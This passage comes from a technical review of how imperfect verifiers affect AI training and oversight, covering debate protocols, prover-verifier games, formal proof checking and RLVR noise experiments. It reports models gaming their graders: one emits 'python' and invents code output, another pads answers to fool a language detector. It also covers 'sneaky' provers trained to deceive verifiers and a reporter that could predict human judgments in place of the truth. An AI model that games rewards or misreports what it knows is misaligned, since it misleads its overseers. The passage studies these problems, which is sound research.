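In the first row, the errors could be arranged so that exactly one step fails each time, with every step equally likely to fail. Each step is then wrong only 1% of the time, but the main claim always fails. In the second row, the main claim fails only if 50 tests fail together, which can happen at most 2% of the time if each test fails 1% of the time. The last row shows that a narrow majority isn't enough for stability.

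Suppose that the main claim is true, but a dishonest estimator gives it a probability of zero. If all 100 tests pass and the claim needs most of them, the estimator must claim that at least 50 fail. It must therefore give at least one test a 50% or lower chance of passing. The prover chooses that test, a person confirms that it passed, and the prover earns at least 0.5. With *ρ* set to 2 and one level of decomposition, the theorem guarantees the prover 0.25.

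If the claim depends on all 100 steps, the estimator can give each step a 99% probability of being correct, on the grounds that exactly one is wrong and it can't tell which. A person then confirms whichever step the prover chooses, and the prover's reward is only 0.01.

An honest estimator would give the same probabilities for an obfuscated argument with one wrong step that neither side can find. The person would confirm the chosen step 99 times out of 100. A lying prover that kept saying the estimates were too low would gain 0.01 each of those times and lose 0.99 the other time, for an average of zero. So the rewards for the true argument and its imitation differ by only 0.01, the same gap as in the example with ten checks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some problems may have arguments that the prover can solve completely but only in unstable form, and that on those, the protocol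 "errs on the side of safety" and rejects the prover's argument.

A true answer needs only one stable argument to win, and training should encourage the prover to find it, for example when a programmer supplies more tests. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) suggests rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against mistaken human answers, but an argument can still depend on every step.

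The protocol could also admit fragile arguments, but they would require more debates, and the protocol saves work only on arguments that can survive some errors. The verdict on a claim can change only if at least one subclaim's answer changes, so *ρ* never needs to be larger than the number of subclaims. Suppose each claim in an argument splits into three subclaims, through four levels, so that the argument rests on 81 basic claims. If each claim needs all three of its subclaims, *ρ* is 3. The number of debates needed before the rewards become informative is on the order of *ρ*^*d*, here 3⁴ = 81, so the debaters might as well check every basic claim. If all the subclaims are true and any two of the three are enough, *ρ* is 1.5, and the number of debates needed falls to the order of 1.5⁴, or about 5.

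Even a better protocol probably has to give up some true answers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a successor in which the challenger can win by showing that the prover's decomposition is too sensitive. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim and the debate continues. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it. If the prover says that two thirds do, but fewer than half do, then at least a quarter of the papers it listed as supporting the claim don't. The challenger can catch the lie at least a quarter of the time by picking one of them at random. If the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrongly listed paper would overturn it, and the challenger would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, the prover loses for making such an argument, even if all 50 papers do support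 the claim.

This successor improves on prover-estimator debate in other ways, since its guarantees hold for each question rather than on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. But Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better on fragile arguments if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning it can ask people for answers but can't use knowledge of how they reach them. Any such protocol needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* queries to find a flawed subclaim with reasonable probability.

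Removing the second debater doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues designed single-prover protocols, partly because two debaters may not be equally capable. One group of these protocols works only if the result stays the same when a small share of the human answers are wrong. Their paper cites a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showing that no protocol of this kind can handle all computations. If the result depends on every human answer, the verifier has to check them all.

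The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has described a debate protocol in which the challenger may overwrite a small share of the human answers. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can win only with an argument that survives those changes. The rule is meant to guard against questions that people consistently get wrong. Because nobody knows in advance which questions those are, it also defeats fragile arguments that rest on correct human answers.

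Whether this is too skeptical depends on how reliable the steps are. If people misjudge 1% of steps, and their mistakes are independent, they will misjudge at least one step of a 100-step argument 63% of the time. Distrusting an argument that long seems reasonable when every step requires human judgment, but much less so for a mathematical proof, where each step can be practically certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open which kinds of problems have stable arguments, so we can't yet tell from the theory how many true answers their protocol would lose in practice.

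### Training a model to write checkable answers

In debate, the verifier gets help from an opponent. Another approach is to train the stronger model to write solutions that a weaker verifier can follow. Kirchner and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2024 with models from the GPT-4 family. As a baseline, they rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to check each solution, became slower and less accurate.

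Their alternative was a prover-verifier game played in rounds. In each round, they first trained a small verifier on solutions from earlier provers, half of them correct and half wrong. They then trained the larger model, the prover, which received one of two roles at random. A helpful prover earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, while a "sneaky" prover earned one for wrong solutions that convinced it. The round ended when the sneaky solutions had become as convincing as the helpful ones, and the next verifier learned from both.

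The main version of this game penalized some correct answers on purpose. Even a prover in the helpful role with a correct solution received −1 if the verifier scored that solution at or below the batch average. Kirchner and colleagues found that this version worked better than one that put correctness first.

Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct, but less often correct than those of the model trained only for accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two accuracy figures at about 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". Most of the missing correct answers never reached the verifier, so the gap isn't a false-negative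 rate. It arose because the prover, having learned to write solutions that satisfied the verifier, got fewer problems right.

The verifier's size also mattered. In most of the experiments, it used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to check. A verifier as large as the prover produced strong provers, but their solutions were also hard to check. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed the problems in both cases.

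Kim and Lee's reply, published in February 2026, is that one model shouldn't have to find the answer and explain it at the same time. They first train a solver only to be correct, and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that the verifier can check, and is penalized by its reward if it changes the answer. A sneaky translator, which sees the correct answer, writes convincing arguments for wrong ones, so that the verifier learns to catch them. On 1,024 test problems, the models scored as follows:

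| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system lost almost no accuracy. The design nearly guarantees this, because the translator isn't supposed to change answers. It is harder to tell whether its solutions are easier to check. Kim and Lee didn't test this with people, and report only that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured.

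The experiment was also small and used old models: a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 as solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The ordinary game did far worse than in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Kim and Lee say this may be partly because their version did not let the prover reason before writing its solution. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much accuracy the translator saves.

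School mathematics is a favorable test for translation because every correct answer has a short argument that people can follow. Barnes and Christiano note that long experience may make an expert justifiably confident in an answer even when the expert can't write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A translator can improve an answer's explanation only if such an argument exists and the translator can find it.

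### Formal proof

A formal proof does not depend on persuading a weak judge. The author writes it in a precise language, and a program such as Lean or Rocq checks that every step follows from fixed rules. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) models an LLM's attempts to write such proofs. The LLM finds a proof with some probability *p* if the statement is true and with probability zero if it is false, because the checker rejects every attempt to prove a false statement.

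The false-positive rate is therefore zero and the TPR is *p*. In pessimistic verification, every extra run can reject another correct proof, but here one success is enough. If the attempts are independent, the TPR after *k* of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.3, ten attempts raise the TPR to 97%, and the false-positive rate stays at zero. But if the model can never succeed on a true statement, *p* is zero for that statement and more attempts don't help.

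The checker also rejects every argument that nobody has formalized, however convincing people find it. And it checks only the statement as written, which may not be what the author meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who tries to prove that (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* for all natural numbers will fail, because the statement is true of ordinary subtraction but false in Lean when *a* is 2 and *b* is 3. A mistake in the statement can also make a theorem too easy, and the checker will then accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People still have to read the theorem and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

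Formalization can make very difficult results checkable. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led the Flyspeck project, which completed a formal proof in 2014. A mathematician who can't follow the argument can read the theorem and let a program check the rest, whereas Heegner's readers had to learn Weber's theory or wait for someone who knew it to check his proof.

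Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of an argument that needs all its steps. A debate protocol that samples only a few steps has trouble with such arguments, but a computer can check every step of a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols combine debate with computer checking. Debaters would have to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, and prover-estimator debate would handle claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

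That would leave arguments in which every step matters and needs human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a legal contract, and mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A contract may be sound only if every clause is, and no proof checker can determine how a court will read a clause. The debater may therefore have to write out the whole argument, and if that would take too long, the verifier may have to reject a sound contract.

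## What wrongful rejection does to a model's capability

When a verifier rejects a correct answer in training, that answer is lost and the policy also becomes less likely to answer that way again, whereas wrongly rejecting a contract in a debate loses only that contract. How much this harms the model's abilities depends largely on whether the rejections are random or follow a pattern the model can learn.

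### Random errors slow learning

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how random errors affect GRPO, the training algorithm described in the first section. "Random" here means that all correct answers to a question are equally likely to be rejected, and all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted.

Let *c* be the share of the policy's answers to a question that are correct, and FPR the false-positive rate. The average reward is:

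*m* = *c* × TPR + (1 − *c*) × FPR = FPR + *J* × *c*

Each reward is 0 or 1, so their standard deviation *σ* is √(*m*(1 − *m*)). GRPO subtracts *m* from each reward and divides by *σ*. In a large group, a correct answer therefore gets an average advantage of (TPR − *m*)/*σ*, and a wrong answer gets (FPR − *m*)/*σ*. These averages differ by *J*/*σ*.

That difference drives the learning. If training takes small steps, *c* grows at a rate proportional to:

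(*J*/*σ*) × *c*²(1 − *c*)²

One factor of *c*(1 − *c*) appears because training needs both correct and wrong answers to compare, and the other because a probability close to 0 or 1 is hard to change. Only *J* can be negative, so its sign determines whether the policy gets better or worse. The policy improves if *J* is above 0 and drifts without improving if *J* is 0. If *J* is below 0, wrong answers receive higher rewards than correct ones on average, and training makes the policy worse.

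The invented verifier from the first section has a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 5%. For a policy that is right 40% of the time, *J*/*σ* is 0.70/0.47, or about 1.49. With a perfect verifier it would be 2.04, so the policy learns about 73% as fast as it would with a perfect one.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped unit-test verdicts at chosen rates, trained for two passes through the problems, and repeated each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

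| *J* | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

A model trained with a verifier that rejected 70% of correct answers still improved, but less than half as much as it did with a perfect verifier.

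The two verifiers with a *J* of 0.3 did not do equally well, and *σ* may explain why. If the policy gets 12.8% of its answers right, *J*/*σ* is about 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives. In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the values are closer, about 0.75 and 0.60. By the formula, false negatives do less harm than false positives at the same *J* while the policy is right less than half the time, and more harm once it is right more than half the time.

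Results from other experiments differ on which error is worse. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 48.4 to 47.8, while accepting 10% of wrong ones lowered it to 46.8. But *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, which used two small Qwen models and the grade-school problems of GSM8K, found that false negatives did damage faster than false positives. Those problems are easy, so the models may have spent much of their training above the halfway point, where the formula predicts this result. Comparing easy and hard questions at a fixed *J* would test that explanation.

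The theory also predicts that random errors change how fast a policy improves but not how good it eventually becomes. Training with a verifier whose *J* is 0.5 would then take about twice as many steps. The runs by Rad and colleagues were too short to check this. In the GSM8K study, sampling more answers per question to make up for the errors did not close the gap in accuracy, and each increase in computing power helped less than the last.

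Even in theory, longer training doesn't always close the gap. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower *J* weakens the reward's effect, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains.

### Hard problems lose the most

On a hard question, the policy may find only one correct answer in eight attempts. If the verifier rejects that answer, the whole group can be left without a reward, and the policy learns nothing from those attempts.

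If the policy succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that all eight answers are wrong is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A perfect verifier therefore rewards at least one answer in 57% of groups. If the verifier rejects half of the correct answers at random, each attempt earns a reward only 5% of the time, and the share of groups with a reward falls to 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The same calculation for other success rates, assuming that the verifier accepts no wrong answers, gives:

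| Policy's success rate | Groups with a reward, perfect verifier | Groups with a reward, half of correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 33.7% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 3.9% |

At the same error rate, the easiest of these questions loses about a tenth of its useful groups and the hardest loses nearly half. In practice, graders without an answer key also reject correct answers far more often on hard problems than on easy ones.

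If a verifier rejects half of correct answers at random, more samples make up for it. At a 10% success rate, sixteen attempts under this verifier produce at least one reward 56% of the time, almost as often as eight attempts under a perfect one. But if the verifier instead accepts every correct answer to half of the questions and none to the other half, only 28% of groups earn a reward with eight samples and 41% with sixteen. No number of samples can raise the share above 50%, because the policy never earns a reward on the other half of the questions, just as if it couldn't solve them.

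Errors that affect a whole group of answers at once are much less harmful if they don't recur. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on simple Python problems and reversed 10% of the test results. The final score was 0.884 without errors, 0.883 when they reversed the results for entire groups, and 0.863 when they reversed the results for individual answers, though the last score comes from only two runs.

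Reversing every verdict in a group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average update still points the right way, at 80% of its normal strength. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, so a question that got a reversed verdict on one pass usually got the right one on the next. But a checker that can't parse the notation of a correct answer will reject it on every pass.

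A wrong acceptance also does the most damage on hard questions. *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a Stanford student project by Budianu and Bejar, discusses an algorithm that gives extra weight to rare successes. If *K* of *N* answers succeed, each success gets a weight of (*N* − *K*)/*K*. With eight answers, a lone success gets a weight of 7, while four successes get a weight of 1 each. If the verifier accepts one wrong answer and rejects the other seven answers, the wrong answer also gets a weight of 7. GRPO has a milder version of this problem, so relaxing a verifier to accept rare correct answers on hard questions can easily backfire.

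### Rechecking the rejected answers

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured these losses in real training. It began with the audit mentioned in the first section. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote four answers to each of the more than 250,000 mathematics problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified, and Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, graded them. Of the answers it rejected, 38.5% were correct.

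Two language models then reread the rejected answers that were in the required format, and Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if both models accepted it. About 87,000 answers passed. The team checked 200 of them by hand and disagreed with the models on one. The most common cause of the wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as writing an interval where the key has an inequality.

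Next they trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 hard questions, with eight answers per question and rewards from Prime Verifier. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct answer for 50% of the questions, while the language models judging the same answers found none for only 35%. So on 15% of the questions, the model being trained had answered correctly at least once but received no reward. The gap narrowed later in training, but by the end Prime Verifier had rejected at least one correct answer on about half of the questions.

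To recover these answers, Xu and colleagues trained a second verifier, TinyV, from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It learned from 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong ones, and it sees the question, the key and the model's answer. The system consults TinyV only when Prime Verifier rejects an answer, which adds about 6% to the training time. They then compared training with and without it:

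| Model | Verifier in training | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prime Verifier | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prime Verifier | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | With TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

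Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions selected because their answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The training questions had already produced false negatives, so the gain would probably be smaller with a more ordinary set.

The other three tests may understate the gain, however, because Xu and colleagues graded them with Prime Verifier, the same checker that had rejected so many correct answers. A model trained on that checker's verdicts has practiced writing answers the checker accepts.

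A simpler way to avoid wrongful rejections is to train only on questions whose answers are easy to check. The team tried this with 5,000 questions from another dataset, most of them with plain numerical answers. These models scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, lower than models trained on harder-to-check questions with Prime Verifier alone. The two sets of questions differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that training on harder-to-check questions can improve a model more than leaving them out, even when the checker wrongly rejects many correct answers.

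A second verifier that looks only at rejections can add false positives but never remove any. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's own false-positive rate is unreported. In the experiment by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, the small verifier that accepted a single opening brace also checked only rejected answers.

### Correcting the update without finding the answers

A developer who knows how often the verifier errs can compensate without rechecking every rejection. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

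The "backward" correction changes the rewards so that they are right on average, usually by replacing each reward *r* with (*r* − FPR)/*J*. For the invented verifier, an accepted answer gets 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, and a rejected one gets −0.05/0.70, or about −0.07. A correct answer is accepted 75% of the time and rejected 25% of the time, so its average reward is 1. The average for a wrong answer is 0. A perfect verifier would give these same rewards.

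The "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate. It reweights the updates so that, on average, they point in the same direction as under a perfect verifier. If the false-negative rate is 25%, accepted answers get a weight of +0.25 and rejected ones −0.75. A correct answer then averages 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0, and a wrong answer averages −0.70 if the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers. Training therefore penalizes wrong answers and, on average, neither rewards nor penalizes correct ones. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck some of the rejections.

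Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in one test, where the checker rejected correct answers because of their format. With real verifiers, it raised scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues derived a similar correction that raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

These methods correct rewards on average, but they can't correct individual verdicts. If a group of eight answers contains one correct answer and the verifier rejects all eight, knowing the error rate doesn't reveal which one was correct. Dividing by a small *J* also magnifies the random variation in the rewards, so the backward correction gets noisier as the verifier gets worse. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) describe the correction by Cai's team as effectively a change in the learning rate. That is fair when errors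 are random and equally common on every question, because they then only shrink the signal.

Both corrections assume that the error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the answer keys contained wrong answers that the model tended to give. The forward correction failed there even with the true error rates, which are averages over all questions and don't capture how a wrong key affects a particular question.

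Rewards alone can't reveal this kind of problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the information available during ordinary training is, in general, not enough to identify wrongly accepted answers, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct ones. The paper's correction uses audits, in which a more reliable source checks some of the answers.

### Errors that a model can learn to avoid or exploit

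A checker that rejects fractions followed by a period makes the same error every time, so a policy can learn to leave out the period. Egashira and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, studied how such consistent errors affect training. They chose a task that a program can grade perfectly, sums of several decimal numbers such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and then deliberately added grading errors.

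They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps on new problems each time. Both started with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% under a perfect verifier. The team tracked the reward that each model received and, separately, how many of its answers were really correct. The main results were:

| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
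| Random false negatives or false positives | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common LaTeX formula marker | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

A delayed model improved more slowly but ended up about as accurate as one with a perfect verifier. A model that plateaued stopped improving too early, and a model that collapsed lost the ability it had started with. At least one delayed model was an exception. Gupta and Joshi note that OLMo ended up less accurate when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random.

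When the verifier rejected answers containing a LaTeX marker, the models first stopped using the marker and then learned arithmetic normally. False positives gave them no such reason to adapt. When the verifier accepted answers that were close enough to correct, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, which left the models little to learn from.

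The two trigger words led to different results because models behaved differently when they used them. Models that learned to say "Certainly" still worked through the sum, while those that learned to say "python" wrote code, made up its output, and gave that number as the answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, final accuracy was 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a perfect verifier.

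The English experiment shows that a model can overcome a very high rate of wrongful rejection if it can find a way around it. At first the verifier rejected nearly all correct answers, because the models nearly always wrote in English. *J*, the measure from the first part of this section, was close to zero, and a model facing random errors at that rate would have learned very slowly. But the few correct answers that didn't count as English earned a reward, and training made answers like them more common. Qwen switched to Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved. OLMo instead inserted repetitive English words that caused the language-detection program to stop classifying its answers as English.

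So *J* can change during training when errors follow a pattern, and its starting value is a poor guide to the result. It can also mislead in the other direction. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong numbers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer, the initial false-positive rate fell but final accuracy got worse. The one-sided range seems to have taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

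In these experiments, the policy could easily avoid the rejected answers, since a sum is just as correct in Chinese as in English. Doing so still had side effects, because most users who ask in English don't want an answer in Chinese or one padded with repeated words. In other cases, the correct answer depends on the feature the verifier rejects. If a proof needs an unfamiliar theory, as Heegner's did, the policy can only avoid the theory by giving up the proof.

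Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in a whole domain, training on that domain can at best plateau. They didn't run this experiment, but the result follows from the advantage formula. The text normalizer in Xin's audit, which rejected every rewritten set, is close to a real example. If it rejects every form in which a policy writes sets, the policy will learn nothing from problems whose answers are sets, however long it trains on them.

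### When one correct method crowds out another

Many problems have several correct solutions, and a verifier may accept some more readily than others. Suppose a policy solves a problem by a familiar method with probability *x* and by an unusual one with probability *y*, and the verifier accepts the two methods at rates *a* and *b*. Together they contribute *ax* + *by* to the average reward. If *a* is larger than *b*, moving probability from the unusual method to the familiar one raises the reward without changing how often the policy is right.

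A simple model of training shows how quickly this could happen. Rad and colleagues describe a version of the update that multiplies the probability of each method by *e* raised to a small step size times its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Each update therefore multiplies the ratio *x*/*y* by e^(*s*(*a* − *b*)), where *s* is the step size divided by *σ*. If *s* is 0.1 and the verifier accepts 90% of familiar solutions and 60% of unusual ones, each update multiplies the ratio by e^0.03, an increase of about 3%. After 100 updates the ratio is about 20 times as large, so a policy that began using both methods equally now uses the familiar one 95% of the time.

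This is an inference from a simplified model, not a measured result. That model treats a whole method as a single choice and ignores what the policy learns from other problems. A real policy may retain an unusual method because it works on questions where the familiar one fails.

Policies can lose variety even when the verifier treats all correct methods equally. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual training objective depends only on the total probability of accepted answers, not on how it is spread among them, so nothing keeps the rarer ones from disappearing. Rad and colleagues derive that in ordinary GRPO, the most common correct method tends to displace the others. A method grows if its share of the correct answers is larger than the sum of the squares of all the shares. With shares of 60% and 40%, that sum is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the first method grows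 and the second shrinks. If a policy has settled on one method, that is therefore not good evidence that its verifier rejects the others.

There is little direct evidence on unequal rejection. In the closest experiments, Egashira and colleagues rejected answers in one format or language, and the models switched to another. This shows that a policy will abandon a rejected form of answer, which gives the inference some support, but changing an answer's format is different from changing the method used to solve the problem.

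*The Illusion of Diversity* measured the share of problems a model solves at least once in 32 attempts, which comes closer to measuring variety. That share fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% when the verifier rejected 10% of correct answers, compared with 67.7% when it accepted 10% of wrong ones. But the verifier rejected correct answers at random, so those using common and rare methods were equally likely to be rejected. A better test would use a verifier that rejects, say, half of all correct geometric solutions and no correct algebraic ones, and count how often the trained model still uses geometry.

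### Rejection when choosing among finished answers

Verifiers also select answers after training, as in the systems described earlier that keep producing answers until a grader accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *Inference Scaling fLaws* that false negatives matter less than false positives in these systems, because the system can try again.

If a verifier accepts no wrong answers and rejects correct ones at random, the user still gets a correct answer, but after more attempts on average. A model that is correct 10% of the time needs an average of ten attempts with a perfect verifier, and twenty with one that rejects half of the correct answers.

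More attempts compensate less for wrongful rejections if the verifier also accepts some wrong answers, because each wrongful rejection gives a wrong answer another chance to be accepted first. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%. If it rejects half of the correct answers, that chance falls to 53%, and more attempts don't raise it.

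Repeated attempts may also stop being worthwhile after a point. Stroebl and colleagues simulated repeated attempts at short programming tasks, with a penalty for accepting a wrong program. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. The tasks that remain after a few attempts are mostly hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard task is more likely to be wrong. A system that should stop after five attempts can't make up for many wrongful rejections by trying again.

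Wrongful rejections compound when a verifier checks each step while the model is still writing. As in pessimistic verification, every check has to pass, so a verifier that accepts each correct step 95% of the time, with independent errors, accepts only 36% of correct 20-step solutions. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes this kind of compounding, in which errors that look harmless at each step can ruin the standard methods for generating an answer.

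Drawing more samples doesn't help when the verifier rejects every correct answer to a problem. If it also accepts 5% of wrong answers, a system that tries up to 100 times will almost certainly accept a wrong one. In 2024, Stroebl and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether such total rejection happens in practice. OpenAI's later audits of coding benchmarks suggest that it does, or nearly does. In the `get_annotation` task, for example, a model could write any number of working solutions without guessing the function name that the hidden tests require.

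## What wrongful rejection does to a model's reasons for being honest

The models that switched to Chinese to get past their verifier still added the numbers correctly. But suppose a verifier usually rejects the true answer, however the model writes it, and often accepts a false one. A model that has worked out the true answer then gets more reward for giving the false one. Wrongful rejection could therefore teach a model to misreport what it knows, in addition to slowing its learning.

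### When a doubted answer pays better

Suppose a model has found two possible answers to a question, and exactly one of them is true. It gives the unusual answer a 90% chance of being true and the conventional answer 10%. It can also say that it doesn't know. The grader pays 1 for an answer it accepts and nothing otherwise:

| Answer | Accepted if true | Accepted if false | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
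| Unusual | 30% | 5% | 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.275 |
| Conventional | 90% | 50% | 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.54 |
| "I don't know" | – | – | 0 |

On average, the model gets almost twice as much reward for the answer it doubts as for the unusual answer it believes. The unusual answer would earn more if the grader accepted true unusual answers more than about 59% of the time, instead of 30%. It would also earn more if the grader accepted false conventional answers less than about 21% of the time, instead of 50%. So wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance both contribute to the problem.

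If a grader's error rates are the same for every answer and *J* is above zero, the answer more likely to be true earns more on average. Wrongful rejection alone therefore gives a model no reason to prefer an answer it doubts. For example, if the grader accepted 30% of true answers and 5% of false ones, whether unusual or conventional, the unusual answer would earn 0.275 and the conventional one 0.075. The incentive to misreport appears when acceptance depends on something besides the truth, such as how familiar an answer looks.

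Training can push the model toward conventional answers without the model calculating any of this. Over 1,000 questions like this one, the grader would accept about 275 answers if the model always gave the unusual one and about 540 if it always gave the conventional one, and training makes accepted answers more common. Training might do this by changing what the model believes, in which case the model has become mistaken rather than dishonest. It is dishonest only if it still represents the unusual answer as more likely to be correct but gives the conventional one.

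### Reporting the truth or predicting the grader

This incentive is part of a larger problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan might tamper with the camera or leave a fake diamond on the pedestal and still produce a video that looks good.

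To predict that video, the AI must represent the tampering. The developers therefore train another part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They want a "direct translator", which puts the AI's own understanding of the situation into human terms. They might instead get a "human simulator", which answers with what a person watching the video would conclude.

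People supply the labels for this training. If someone watches a video of a fake diamond and labels the real one as safe, the direct translator loses reward for its true answer, and because the question is yes-or-no, the false answer is accepted. Christiano and colleagues point out that any human mistake makes training favor the simulator, which copies the mistake. If people label 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong in predictable ways, the translator matches 980 labels and a perfect simulator matches all 1,000.

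Unpredictable mistakes don't have this effect. If people mislabel 2% of cases at random, the true answer is still the best guess for every label.

Removing all the labeling mistakes wouldn't solve the problem either. If people label only cases they can get right, the translator and the simulator give identical answers in training, so the labels can't determine which one training produces. The two differ later, on plans too complicated for people to follow. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues mostly set human mistakes aside and concentrate on the harder case, where every label is correct. A grader that rejected fewer correct answers would remove one pressure toward the simulator, but it wouldn't guarantee an honest reporter.

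### Students that copy a weaker supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., OpenAI, 2023) measured how far strong models copy a supervisor's mistakes by fine-tuning them on labels from weaker models. Wherever the weak model was wrong, training penalized the true answer. A strong model that only learned to fit the labels would therefore be no more accurate than its supervisor.

A student model at the level of GPT-4, supervised by one at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the gap between the two. But students often agreed with their supervisor more frequently than it was right, which is only possible if they copied some of its mistakes. When the gap in ability was large, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. On language tasks, stopping training at the peak would have recovered another 15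 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires the true labels.

Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's label, reduced the copying further. Burns and colleagues warned that results with human supervisors may be worse. Language models learn to predict human writing during pretraining, so they may copy human mistakes much more easily than a small model's. A consistent human prejudice against unusual answers would probably be among the easiest mistakes to copy.

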